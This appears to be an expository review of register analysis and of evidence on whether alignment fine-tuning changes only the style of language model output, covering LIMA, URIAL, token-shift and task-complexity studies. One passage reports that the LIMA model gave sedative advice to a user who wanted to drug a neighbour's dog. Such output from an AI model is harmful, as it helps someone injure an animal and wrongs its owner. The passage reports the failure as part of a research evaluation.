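# What alignment fine-tuning changes in a language model's text: evidence from register analysis

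## Registers, how they are measured, and how a base model becomes a chat model

Alignment fine-tuning is the further training that turns a base language model into a chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A base model is a neural network trained only to predict text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it can continue the text by drawing one token after another. If the text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions of the same sort, since web pages contain both. The chat model is the same network with different weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It answers the question, usually in full, polite sentences and often with headings or a list, and it refuses some requests.

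Alignment fine-tuning may change only the wording of a model's text, so that the chat model draws on the same knowledge and makes the same claims as the base model, but in the grammar and layout of a helpful assistant. It may also change the content, so that the chat model writes about other subjects, takes other positions or omits facts that the base model would have given. Both could be true to some degree, and wording and content are not always easy to separate. For example, "The drug may help" differs from "The drug helps" by little more than a hedge, but it makes a weaker claim. The distinction bears on how deep alignment goes, because training that changed only the wording would leave the base model's tendencies largely in place.

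### Register, style and topic

A register is a language "variety associated with a particular situation of use", according to the definition by the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad that Argamon (2019) adopts in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*. Registers can be as broad as writing in general or as narrow as the methods section of a chemistry paper, with conversation and academic prose among them. To describe a register, a linguist sets out the situation, the linguistic features that are frequent in it, and the reasons those features suit it. For example, people talking face to face share a time and place, so they can say "put it there", while a written manual has to name the object and the shelf. Because such features serve a purpose, some researchers refuse to treat them as merely superficial, though this is only one of their reasons.

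In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Yang and Carpuat (2025) use "style" only for the language habits of one person, or of a group in some period. Two reporters who cover the same match for the same newspaper write in one register but may have recognisably different styles. Computer scientists often use "style" more loosely, for formality or for positive and negative sentiment, but Yang and Carpuat argue that formality is closer to register and sentiment closer to content. The border between register and style is disputed. They cite the linguist Jack Grieve, who holds that "authors write in subtly different registers", so that the counts that separate registers also separate authors.

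When a chat model answers a how-to question with numbered steps, the steps suit the situation and belong to register. If such features also appear in the model's short stories, where nothing in the situation calls for them, they look much more like style.

Topic is what a text is about, and it shows mostly in content words such as "enzyme" or "midfielder". Argamon contrasts such topical features with stylistic ones, including the frequencies of function words (words with a grammatical role, such as "of" and "but"), grammatical constructions and sentence length. Topic also affects stylistic features a little. For example, someone who recounts last year's holiday will use the past tense, whatever their style.

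### Biber's method

In *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), Biber made register measurable by counting 67 lexical and grammatical features in texts from 23 registers. The features include contractions, first-person pronouns, passives without an agent ("the model was fitted") and average word length. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) still uses his list.

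A program labels each word with its part of speech, counts the features and converts most of the counts to rates per 1,000 words, so that long and short texts can be compared. The analyst then standardises each rate by subtracting the average for the whole collection and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, common features such as nouns would outweigh rarer ones. A standardised value of +1.0 means one standard deviation above the average for that feature, as the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* page explains.

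Factor analysis then finds features whose rates rise and fall together from text to text. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to have many first-person pronouns and few nouns. Each pattern is a factor, and each feature has a loading on it, a number whose sign and size give the direction and strength of the link. CMU TextStat's *Introduction to the mda.biber R package*, a software guide, gives 0.35 as the conventional cut-off, and features with weaker loadings do not count towards that factor. The analyst then names the dimension by judging what the factor's features usually do in texts.

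A text's dimension score is the sum of its standardised values for features with positive loadings, minus the sum for features with negative loadings. Nieth and colleagues describe a variant that weights each feature by its published loading, so scores from different programs are not interchangeable. Biber interpreted six dimensions.

| Dimension | High score | Low score | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|
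| 1 | Involved production | Informational production | Raise the score: verbs such as "think", contractions, "I" and "you", present tense. Lower it: nouns, prepositions, long words, adjectives before nouns |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Raise it: past tense, third-person pronouns, verbs such as "say" |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Situation-dependent reference | Raise it: relative clauses with "which" or "who", nominalizations such as "development". Lower it: adverbs of time and place |
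| 4 | Overt persuasion | Neutral exposition | Raise it: infinitives, "will", "must", "if" clauses |
| 5 | Abstract information | Non-abstract information | Raise it: passives, connectives such as "therefore" |
| 6 | Elaboration in real time | Integrated information | Raise it: "that" clauses after verbs, demonstratives such as "this" |

Studies can assign opposite signs to the same dimension, so anyone comparing them has to check which pole is positive. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, list situation-dependent reference as the positive pole of dimension 3, but it is the negative pole in Biber's loadings.

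Dimension 1 matters most for chat models. To illustrate it, here are two invented twenty-word passages about public transport.

Passage A: "I think you're right, but I don't know why it's late, so can't we just wait and see what happens?"

Passage B: "The report on regional transport recommends a cut in fares for students and an increase in services in rural districts."

The example uses only four of the dimension's features. The averages and standard deviations are invented too, and are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. One occurrence in twenty words is a rate of 50 per 1,000 words.

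| Feature | Invented average | Invented standard deviation | A: rate | A: standardised | B: rate | B: standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions (add) | 50 | 50 | 200 | +3 | 0 | −1 |
| First-person pronouns (add) | 50 | 50 | 150 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Nouns (subtract) | 200 | 100 | 0 | −2 | 400 | +2 |
| Prepositions (subtract) | 100 | 50 | 0 | −2 | 250 | +3 |

Passage A scores 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9, because subtracting a negative value adds to the total. Passage B scores −1 − 1 − 2 − 3 = −7. A is involved and B is informational, though they share a topic. A course slide from the National University of Singapore (2004) reproduces the real scale, with face-to-face conversation at about 35, general fiction near 0, academic prose around −15 and official documents lower still.

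Passages this short can illustrate the arithmetic but are unsuitable for research. If the speaker in A had said "do not" instead of "don't", the score would have dropped from 9 to about 7.7. Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neurobiber*, warn that frequencies vary widely in short passages, and their software can record whether a feature is present instead of how often it occurs. Nieth and colleagues found that the features were stable in passages of about 400 tokens or more.

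Argamon points out that Biber's features are local, covering words and sentence structure but not the organisation of the whole text. They do not include headings or bullet points, which are probably the most visible marks of a chat model. Nieth and colleagues also collapse the line breaks and indentation in their human web texts before they count anything.

### Function words, hedges and boosters

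Stylometry, the statistical study of authorship, separately arrived at similar counts. Its classic case is *The Federalist*, a set of essays from 1787 and 1788 that defended the proposed United States constitution. The authorship of twelve essays was disputed between Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. In 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared the rates of common words and concluded that Madison had very probably written all twelve. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words in his known essays, while Madison used it only about once per 5,000.

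Words like "upon" help identify an author because they occur often enough to give steady rates, they depend little on the subject, and writers rarely notice them. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows built a general method on the same idea. His measure, Delta, takes the most frequent words in a collection, standardises their rates as Biber did, and averages the absolute differences between two texts. A small Delta suggests a common author. Yang and Carpuat note that such methods explain little. A classifier may recognise a chat model by its rates of "of" and "but", but this doesn't explain why those rates changed.

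Hedges and boosters are easier to interpret. In the applied linguist Ken Hyland's work on academic writing, writers use hedges ("perhaps", "might", "suggest") to avoid committing fully to a claim and to leave room for other views, and boosters ("clearly", "certainly", "in fact") to express certainty and shut out other views. Biber's category of hedges is narrower. It covers casual expressions such as "something like" and "almost", and it loads on the involved side of dimension 1. Two studies that report hedging rates for the same text may therefore be counting different words.

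### From base model to chat model

In pre-training, the first stage, the training program adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a vast collection of text. For the seven open models that Nieth and colleagues compare, the collections run from 12 to 36 trillion tokens. This training rewards predicting whatever is typical of a given kind of text, so a base model learns many registers, from court rulings to fan fiction. The training text is no longer all written by humans. Milička and colleagues point out that recent base models may have been trained on the output of earlier chat models, so they value OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively uncontaminated.

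Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example prompts paired with answers. Usually only the answer counts towards the objective. Nieth and colleagues report about 4 million examples for Apertus, an open model, and over 10 million for Meta's Llama 3.3. The examples teach the model to answer, and they also carry the register of the person or model that wrote them. Developers format the examples with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's.

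In preference tuning, people or models compare answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. It then adjusts the chat model towards answers with high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by SFT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model, and it also uses the earlier model as a reference. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, the method that Milička and colleagues give for the Claude models, a model compares answers according to written principles. In all these methods, judges compare whole answers. If they prefer answers that are accurate and also prefer answers that are tidy, training strengthens both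 qualities, and the comparisons alone do not separate the two.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that checks whether the final number is correct or the code runs. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that pass. The program doesn't score hedges or tone, but training can still change the wording as a side effect.

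Safety training uses largely the same algorithms as these stages, but with a different aim. Developers apply SFT and preference tuning to requests for dangerous or abusive material, training the model to refuse or give a careful partial answer. They also include harmless requests that look dangerous, so that the model does not learn to refuse those too. Developers commonly mix these examples into the stages above, which makes the effect of safety training on the text hard to isolate.

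Most developers release only the final model, or only a base model and a chat model. The open model family OLMo also includes the intermediate versions, or checkpoints. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All four share an architecture and a pre-training run, so any difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints must come from the training between them. It remains unknown which part of the training data caused the difference.

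### KL divergence and maximum mean discrepancy

Researchers who want to know how far a chat model has moved from its base model can compare the two models' probabilities directly. They give both models the same preceding text and look at the next token. If P(x) is the probability that the chat model gives to token x, and Q(x) the probability that the base model gives to it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

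KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as the chat model favours tokens that the base model thought unlikely. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the chat model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 where the base model gives 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.37 with natural logarithms. With the models swapped it is about 0.51, so the direction matters. The penalty for drift in RLHF is normally a KL divergence of this kind. As a measure of change it is blind to meaning: a move from "But" to "However" can produce the same value as a move from "yes" to "no".

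KL divergence of this sort needs the probabilities of two models, and human writers do not supply any. To compare finished texts, whoever wrote them, Nieth and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They turn each text into a list of 67 standardised feature values and apply a kernel k, a function that is close to 1 for two similar texts and close to 0 for two very different ones. For human texts x and x′ and model texts y and y′, all drawn at random,

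MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average over such draws. In words: how alike the texts are within each collection, minus how alike they are across the two. With a suitable kernel the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. MMD therefore registers differences that averages miss. A model that wrote every text at exactly the human average would match human writers on each mean and still have a positive MMD, because its texts would resemble one another too closely.

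To provide a baseline for interpreting MMD values, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples of human texts from the same register and measured the distance between them. At a sample size of 600 texts, the upper limit of the usual range for MMD² was about 0.0025. If a model scores well above this, its texts differ from human texts more than two samples of human texts usually differ from each other. MMD values are comparable only if they are computed with the same feature space and kernel. Li and colleagues also report MMD, but they compute it from sentence embeddings, lists of 768 numbers that a neural network produces to represent style, so their figures cannot be compared with those of Nieth and colleagues.

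### The continuation test

Comparing base and chat models on whole texts requires a task that both can do. A base model follows instructions poorly, but it can continue a text. Milička and colleagues therefore prompted each model with the first 500 words of human texts and compared its continuations with the rest of the originals. Li and colleagues did the same with short stories, which they cut at 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent.

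Human-written texts also drift between their first and second parts, which gives the design a useful baseline. In the English texts that Milička and colleagues used, the second parts scored on average 1.5 points lower on dimension 1 than the first, a shift towards informational prose. The researchers scale each model's deviation by the variation between the two human parts.

Base models in this test receive only the raw text. Milička and colleagues found that chat models tended to treat a bare text as a problem to solve, answering questions in it, summarising it or rating it. They therefore added an instruction for the chat models to continue "in the same manner and style" for at least five thousand words. As a result, the base model and the chat model differ in both their training and their prompts, and a gap between their texts could come from either.

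A prompt can change a model's measured register even when the weights stay the same. Milička and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, with a short prompt and with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used at the time. With the long prompt, its profile on Biber's dimensions was closer to those of the newer GPT-4 models than to its own profile with the short prompt.

Li and colleagues tested this problem directly by giving their base model the continuation instruction as plain text. They measured how much style varied from story to story, with the human level set to 1. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model scored 3.02 with the raw text and 0.70 with the instruction, while the SFT model scored 0.52. Comparing the raw base model with the SFT model would attribute the whole drop of 2.50 to training, although adding the instruction alone lowered the base model's score by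 2.32. On two collections of amateur and workshop fiction, the instruction barely changed the variation in style, and it did not bring the base model's movement between themes closer to the chat model's pattern in any of the three collections. Length also complicates the comparison, since the raw base model's *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 6 sentences and the SFT model's averaged 31.

The SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints all receive the same instruction in the same template, so the prompt cannot explain differences among them. On *The New Yorker*, for example, the variation in style fell further between SFT and DPO, from 0.52 to 0.34. The test is worst at isolating the effect of the step from base model to SFT, where a model first becomes an assistant.

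Nieth and colleagues object to the continuation test for a different reason. Five hundred words of a news story already display the register of news, so a model only has to continue the pattern, and the result may reflect its pre-training more than any ability to match register to situation. They prefer to give the model a description of the situation, such as the speakers and their topics or a one-sentence summary of a news story, and have it infer the register. This is closer to how people use chat models, but it requires a model that follows instructions, so they left base models out of their study.

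## The view that fine-tuning mainly selects a way of writing

When a base model continues a question with more questions, it may lack only a sign that an answer should come next. If so, alignment fine-tuning adds little knowledge and few abilities, but makes the model write like a helpful assistant by default, using the knowledge and abilities it already had.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

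In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this view its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already produce many kinds of text, and fine-tuning selects one of them. Since fine-tuning would only have to teach the model which format to use, they predicted that a small set of examples would be enough.

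To test the prediction, they trained Meta's base model LLaMA 65B by SFT on 1,000 examples, without preference tuning. They collected 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves, and took the last 50 from an existing set of language tasks. They wanted the questions to be as varied as possible and the answers to be as uniform as possible in style. From Stack Exchange, they dropped answers in the first person, answers that mentioned other answers, and answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096. They also changed the wikiHow opening "This article" to "The following answer". They were selecting by register, though they did not call it that, since first-person pronouns are among the features that raise a text's score on Biber's dimension 1.

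Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. All these systems are long obsolete, but in 2023 it was surprising that a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples could compete at all.

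Two smaller experiments test the hypothesis more directly. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers stayed flat. They also added 30 dialogues to LIMA's 1,000 single questions, and the share of excellent replies in conversation rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, while failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are very few to learn conversation from, and the researchers concluded that the ability came from pre-training.

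The main weakness of this evidence is that the crowd workers' preferences depend partly on style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) reports that a model trained on LIMA's examples could beat a model trained on maths in preference comparisons on maths problems, despite getting many answers wrong.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was also less reliable than commercial models, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a poor answer. Only 13 of the training examples involved toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, yet gave advice on sedatives to a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's dog. The few safety examples may have taught the model how to word a refusal without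 teaching it to recognise reliably when one was needed.

### Comparing the two models token by token

LIMA shows that a small amount of training data can be enough, but it does not show what the training changes in the text. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined this directly.

1. Give the chat model a question and let it write a complete answer by greedy decoding, which means that it always takes the most probable next token.
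2. Pick a position in the answer. Show the base model the question and everything in the answer before that position.
3. Rank all possible next tokens by the probability that the base model gives them, and look up the rank of the token that the chat model chose.
4. Call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is lower than that.
5. Repeat this for every position in the answer.

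The test gives the base model the chat model's text up to each position and checks whether both models would choose the same next token. The base model therefore never writes an answer of its own.

One of their examples asks who created Superman. The chat version of Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster and goes on to describe them as "two American comic book" something. These are the leading candidates for the next token:

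| Rank | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | writers (58%) | artists (48%) |
| 2 | cre (16%) | writers (45%) |
| 3 | artists (13%) | cre (3%) |

("Cre" is presumably the start of "creators".) The chat model writes "artists", which the base model ranks third, so the position is marginal.

Over 1,000 questions, the base version of Llama 2 7B ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining 7.8% counted as shifted. Lin and colleagues made the same comparison for two chat models trained with only supervised fine-tuning, Vicuna 7B (built on Llama 2) and Mistral 7B Instruct. They report the shifted share across the three pairs as 5 to 7% in one place and 5 to 8% in another. The second range fits the Llama 2 figure better.

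The shifted tokens are fairly similar. Many belong to greetings and courtesies, such as "Hello", "Thank" and the "Great" of "Great question". Others introduce a list ("Here are some", "1.") or a closing reminder ("Remember"). A large share come from refusals and warnings: "However", "cannot", "sorry", "Instead". Factual words are mostly unshifted. In an answer about dogs, the base model's first choice matched the chat model's for the name "Chihuahua" and for the animal's weight and length. Lin and colleagues conclude that the chat model draws on knowledge from pre-training and that tuning mainly supplies an assistant's language style.

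The two models' predictions also become more similar as the answer goes on. The KL divergence between them falls with position, and the probability that the base model gives to the chat model's token eventually rises to nearly 1. After about the first five tokens, the chat model's choice ranks, on average, better than fifth in the base model's list. As in the continuation test, the likely reason is that an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" already displays the register. This is perhaps the best evidence for the view, because it suggests that a few words of assistant prose can replace much of the training.

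The two models received different prompts. The Llama 2 chat model had its official template, including a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, respectful and safe, while the base model received the question in a plain template. Some of the "sorry" and "cannot" tokens may therefore come from the system prompt rather than training, in which case 7.8% overstates the effect of training. It is also unclear whether any such percentage can measure how deep a change goes.

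### The same measurement on newer models

The models of 2023 had not gone through RLVR, which is now a standard stage. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, checked the earlier result on Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba. They measured how often two models differ in their most likely next token. Between the base and instruct versions, this rate fell as the answer grew longer and then stayed low, as Lin and colleagues would have predicted.

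Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did not fit the pattern. Li, Yang and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The rate of disagreement dropped to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose to about 0.3 and stayed there. Size alone cannot explain the disagreement, because a small reasoning model from the same family agreed closely with the large one from the start.

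The disputed tokens were still mostly matters of wording, such as "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". They clustered at the beginnings of sentences, where disagreement started at about 0.4 and fell to 0.15 within a few tokens. Two of these words are hedges by Hyland's definition, but at the start of a sentence they often introduce a new attempt at the problem. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following, because a longer context does not close the gap for reasoning.

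*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats Lin and colleagues' procedure on models before and after training on reasoning problems, once with SFT and once with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base to chat (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on reasoning problems (*The Imitation Game*) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
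| GRPO on reasoning problems (*The Imitation Game*) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The first two rows describe different kinds of training, although they look alike. The models in *The Imitation Game* were already instruction-tuned, so they wrote like assistants before the experiment began. After SFT, the shifted words include "requested" and "allowed", which are phrasing from exam questions, but also "algorithm" and "grid", which are partly subject matter. After GRPO, they are words such as "count" and "sum". A small share of shifted tokens therefore does not always mean that those tokens are stylistic.

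The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, trained a true base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two RLVR recipes and compared the results with the original on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of log 2, was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the cautious recipe, SimpleRL, and at more than 83% for the less constrained one, DAPO. Even where the models clearly differed, the RLVR model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions.

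The team then let the base model write solutions, replacing its token with one from the RLVR model only where the two models disagreed strongly. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from about 8% to over 25%, which matches the RLVR model. With DAPO, changing about 280 tokens, or 7.8%, raised it from 8% to over 44%. The base model wrote everything else, so it must already have had most of the skill needed for a correct solution. This supports the hypothesis's claim about abilities more than its claim about style, because right and wrong answers differ in content even when few tokens separate them.

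### A prompt in place of training

If alignment fine-tuning mostly selects a register, a prompt that demonstrates that register should have much the same effect without changing the weights. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL, which puts the same 1,011-token text before every question. The text begins with a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three example questions with answers. The questions are how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are.

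The answers deliberately imitate ChatGPT. Two of the three begin with a greeting, give a numbered list with a short title for each item, and end with a summary and an offer of further help. The answer about torture refuses the request, expresses sympathy and suggests going to the authorities. The answers contain many of the tokens already found to have shifted, including "Hello", "Remember" and "cannot".

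For the evaluation, GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 malicious ones. The averages over all six qualities were:

| Model | Base model, question only | Base model with URIAL | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
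| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the URIAL prompt, the weakest base model closed most of the gap with its official chat model, and the other two surpassed theirs. People who compared 100 pairs of answers mostly saw no difference. They called 71% of the Mistral pairs a tie, preferred URIAL in 20% and the official chat model in 9%.

The style of the examples seems to have mattered a lot. Llama 2 7B averaged 3.18 with a few examples in a plain style, and 3.72 when a search program picked the most similar examples for each question from a collection of 800,000. Three fixed examples in the assistant's style did better than either. Other differences may have contributed, since URIAL also adds the system prompt, and its answers were longer than those that followed the plain examples (200 words against 87). GPT-4 may have scored the longer answers higher for their length. It also gave the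 URIAL answers higher marks for factuality, 4.16 against 3.56, either because the new format drew out more of the model's knowledge or because GPT-4 overrated the accuracy of polished answers.

Examples raised safety scores just as readily. Without them, the Llama 2 7B base model scored 1.57 on malicious requests. It scored 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight, compared with 5.00 for the chat model.

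Some of Lin and colleagues' observations fit the view less well. Mistral 7B Instruct answered no when asked whether Facebook had changed its name, while the base model with URIAL correctly answered that the company was now Meta. They also cite earlier work in which SFT on one instruction set lowered a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3. They use these cases to argue for leaving the weights alone, but if tuning can remove a model's knowledge, or its access to that knowledge, then tuning changes more than style. They also accept that coding, mathematics and autonomous agents may still need training.

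### Task complexity

Small training sets, few changed tokens and short prompts all suggest that fine-tuning adds little, but each measures the amount in a different unit. The original hypothesis also leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these measures and terms with one quantity, the length of a computer program.

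A task T, in their definition, consists of a set of possible inputs with a probability for each, a set of possible outputs, and a rule that scores an output for a given input. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A program's score on the task is its expected score over the inputs, which here is simply its accuracy. The complexity of the task at score d is then

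C(T at d) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d.

For word problems this length is probably enormous. The program would have to contain a grasp of English, some common sense about apples and buses, and a method for planning a calculation. Now suppose that the program may also read the weights of a language model, which the researchers write as θ, and that those weights do not count towards its length:

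C(T at d, given θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d with access to θ.

The program may now be very short, perhaps a few lines of code that load the model and put a prompt in front of each problem. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program with access to a pre-trained model is enough for a high score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to define "short" or "high", so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. This also lets them answer critics who point out that performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning data, because a higher score may need a longer program.

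No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on that length. The researchers looked for short programs in three ways, which correspond to the earlier arguments for the hypothesis.

- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt, restores it and places it before each input. URIAL is a program of this kind.
- **Training examples.** The program stores a few compressed examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers. This is LIMA's approach.
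- **Weights.** The program stores an adapter, a small set of additional weights that someone has trained beforehand, and attaches it to the model.

The base model compresses the prompts and examples by arithmetic coding. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text that the base model predicts well therefore takes few bits to store, and an example in a familiar register adds fewer bits than one in an unfamiliar register. The length of the Python script is also counted, but standard software libraries are not.

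The base models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3. Without help, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The script for a prompting program takes up 3,704 bits, so if this program is of that kind, as most of the shortest ones are, its compressed prompt is only about 80 bytes. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

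Higher scores required much longer programs. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of an ordinary image file, brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. It was roughly 275 times as long as the program that scored six percentage points lower. In general, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest.

The researchers measured instruction following with IFEval, which adds checkable rules to a request, such as "use only lowercase". The best scores required slightly over 10 million bits of information, or about 1.25 megabytes. This is far less than the 23.7 terabytes of text in Olmo3-7B's pre-training, but much more than a prompt contains. In a separate comparison of checkpoints, Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics and 25 million to reach its best on IFEval. Following IFEval's rules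 looks more like choosing a format than solving mathematics problems does, so this result is unexpected if the hypothesis is read loosely to mean that format is the easy part.

The checkpoint comparison also shows what each stage of training contributes. With randomly initialised weights, no program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best program reached 67.6%. Post-training, which includes all alignment fine-tuning, raised the best scores further, but it had a larger effect on how long a program needed to be. Beyond about 10,000 bits, a longer program improved the score very little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes good performance possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

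SmolLM3 fits this view less well. Its pre-trained version reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a new set of weights for the model. Its post-trained version reached 82.8%. All these program lengths are upper limits, so a shorter or better program may exist. The developers of both model families also included material based on GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the effect.

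Even a short program can change more than style. An instruction to argue the opposite of whatever the user believes would fit into a few dozen bytes and would change the content of almost every answer. Low task complexity shows that the base model already contains most of what a task requires, but it doesn't show that only the wording of the output changes.

The tasks also don't cover alignment in the sense that matters for safety. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call models "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" to avoid this confusion. Their scores measure whether a number is right, a translation matches or a rule about commas is followed, not refusals, honesty, opinions or values. They suggest that future work could use the same method to estimate how much easier a harmful task becomes once a developer releases a model's weights.

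## The views that fine-tuning changes more than style

Two groups of researchers reject the idea that fine-tuning is superficial, for unrelated reasons. Some machine learning researchers agree that wording and layout are superficial, but find that fine-tuning also improves a model's mathematics and reasoning. Some linguists doubt that wording is superficial, arguing that grammatical features serve particular functions, so a text with different features may serve a different function.

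### More examples, better reasoning

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tests the hypothesis on tasks that have right and wrong answers, instead of the open-ended requests in LIMA's evaluation.

The researchers ran SFT on base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with training sets of 100 to 10,000 examples. The tasks were school mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-hop questions, in which the model has to find one fact in order to look up another. If a few examples were enough, accuracy would rise quickly and then level off. Instead, accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

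P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. For example, with an invented b of 8 the factor is 10^(1/8), or about 1.33, so a model that scores 30% after 100 examples would score 40% after 1,000 and 53% after 10,000. The law has to break down eventually, since accuracy cannot pass 100%.

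The researchers examined the wrong answers of two Llama 3 models to find out what the extra examples improved. They had trained the models to answer in a fixed format, with a chain of sub-questions, an answer to each, and a marked final answer. GPT-4o checked every wrong answer for formatting and reasoning errors, and in mathematics for calculation errors as well. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, but reasoning and calculation errors kept falling up to the full training set. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis describes style well but is "at best, an over-simplification" of the rest.

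They add that the total number of mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98 for the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics) than with format errors (0.93). This adds little evidence, because each figure is based on only four versions of the model, and a wrong answer to a word problem will nearly always contain a reasoning or calculation error. The different speeds at which the two kinds of error fell are better evidence.

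A direct comparison with LIMA supports the same conclusion. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics model's in 0.24%. On multi-hop questions it preferred the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%, so preference judgements are not always this misleading.

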